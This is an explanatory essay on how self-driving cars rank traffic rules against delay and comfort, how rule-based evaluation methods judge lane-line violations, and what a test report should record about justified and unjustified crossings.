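A manufacturer that ranks avoiding delay above obeying a double yellow line decides in advance that thousands of cars will break the law whenever it saves time, whereas a driver who crosses the line to pass a lorry decides only for one car on one day. The manufacturer could also define "delay" so broadly that every slow cyclist justifies a crossing. This is a strong objection to letting companies write the order of priority themselves.

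The usual reply is that every planner already ranks rules, even if nobody has written the ranking down. A planner that never crosses a lane marking ranks that rule above everything else, including making way for an ambulance behind it. If a planner uses a weighted sum, the weights set the ranking. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and interpret this as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side. No such priority had been published, so nobody outside the company could have objected to it beforehand.

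The reply is a good argument for writing the order down, but not for any particular order. A rulebook can rank every traffic law above progress and comfort, and allow violations only to protect people. Under that order, the car would swerve over the line to avoid a crash but wait behind the lorry. While waiting, it could call a remote operator or ask for someone to put up signs, which would make the crossing lawful. If an ambulance came up behind, the order would need a separate priority for letting it through.

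### What should the test report?

One option is to judge the drive against the whole rulebook. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which a drive that breaks a rule still passes if the program can't find another drive that does better under the priority order. The program first looks for a drive that satisfies every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the rules group by group, starting with the least important.

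If the rule against delay ranks above the clearance rule, and the clearance rule above the lane-marking rule, the wide crossing passes, while the narrow crossing and waiting fail. If the lane-marking rule ranks first, only waiting passes. The verdict therefore depends on the order, and a manufacturer that chose its own order would be choosing the standard its software is judged by.

The method has two further weaknesses. According to *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), an earlier version of the work, a drive fails if even a slightly better alternative existed. A car that crossed by 2.0 metres could fail because 1.99 would have been possible. The program also has data on how all the other road users moved during the whole drive. If the lorry left after 30 seconds, the program can take that into account, although this information could not have been available to the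 car in advance.

A better report would keep the legal verdict separate from the justification. For the wide crossing, it could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Legal verdict | Fail, up to 2.0 metres over a double yellow line |
| Reason for the crossing | A stationary lorry blocked the lane |
| Alternatives | Waiting, with a delay of 600 seconds; crossing narrowly, with 0.5 metres too little clearance |
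| Priority order | Collision, delay, clearance, line |
| Who approved the order | The manufacturer |

The crossing still fails the check because Californian law doesn't permit it. A regulator can see that the company, not the state, ranked avoiding delay above obeying the line. A developer can sort the failures by whether they have a justification. Apollo's left turn onto the yellow line would have none, because staying in the lane would have broken no other rule. That failure should go straight to the people who fix the software.

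Current designs already produce some of this record. The planner of Hajieghrary and colleagues logs how far it relaxed each rule in every planning cycle, ten times a second. It does not log the alternatives it rejected, but Wu and Lyu's method does produce them. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* recommends that a safety operator or an automatic checker approve each intentional violation before the car carries it out. Without that approval, the paper recommends that the car switch to a manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

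The test program should use the true positions in the simulator, not the car's log, to decide whether breaking a rule was justified. If the driving software mistakes a queue at a red light for a row of broken-down vehicles, it will overtake the queue across the double yellow line and log a reason that would be valid only if the vehicles had broken down.
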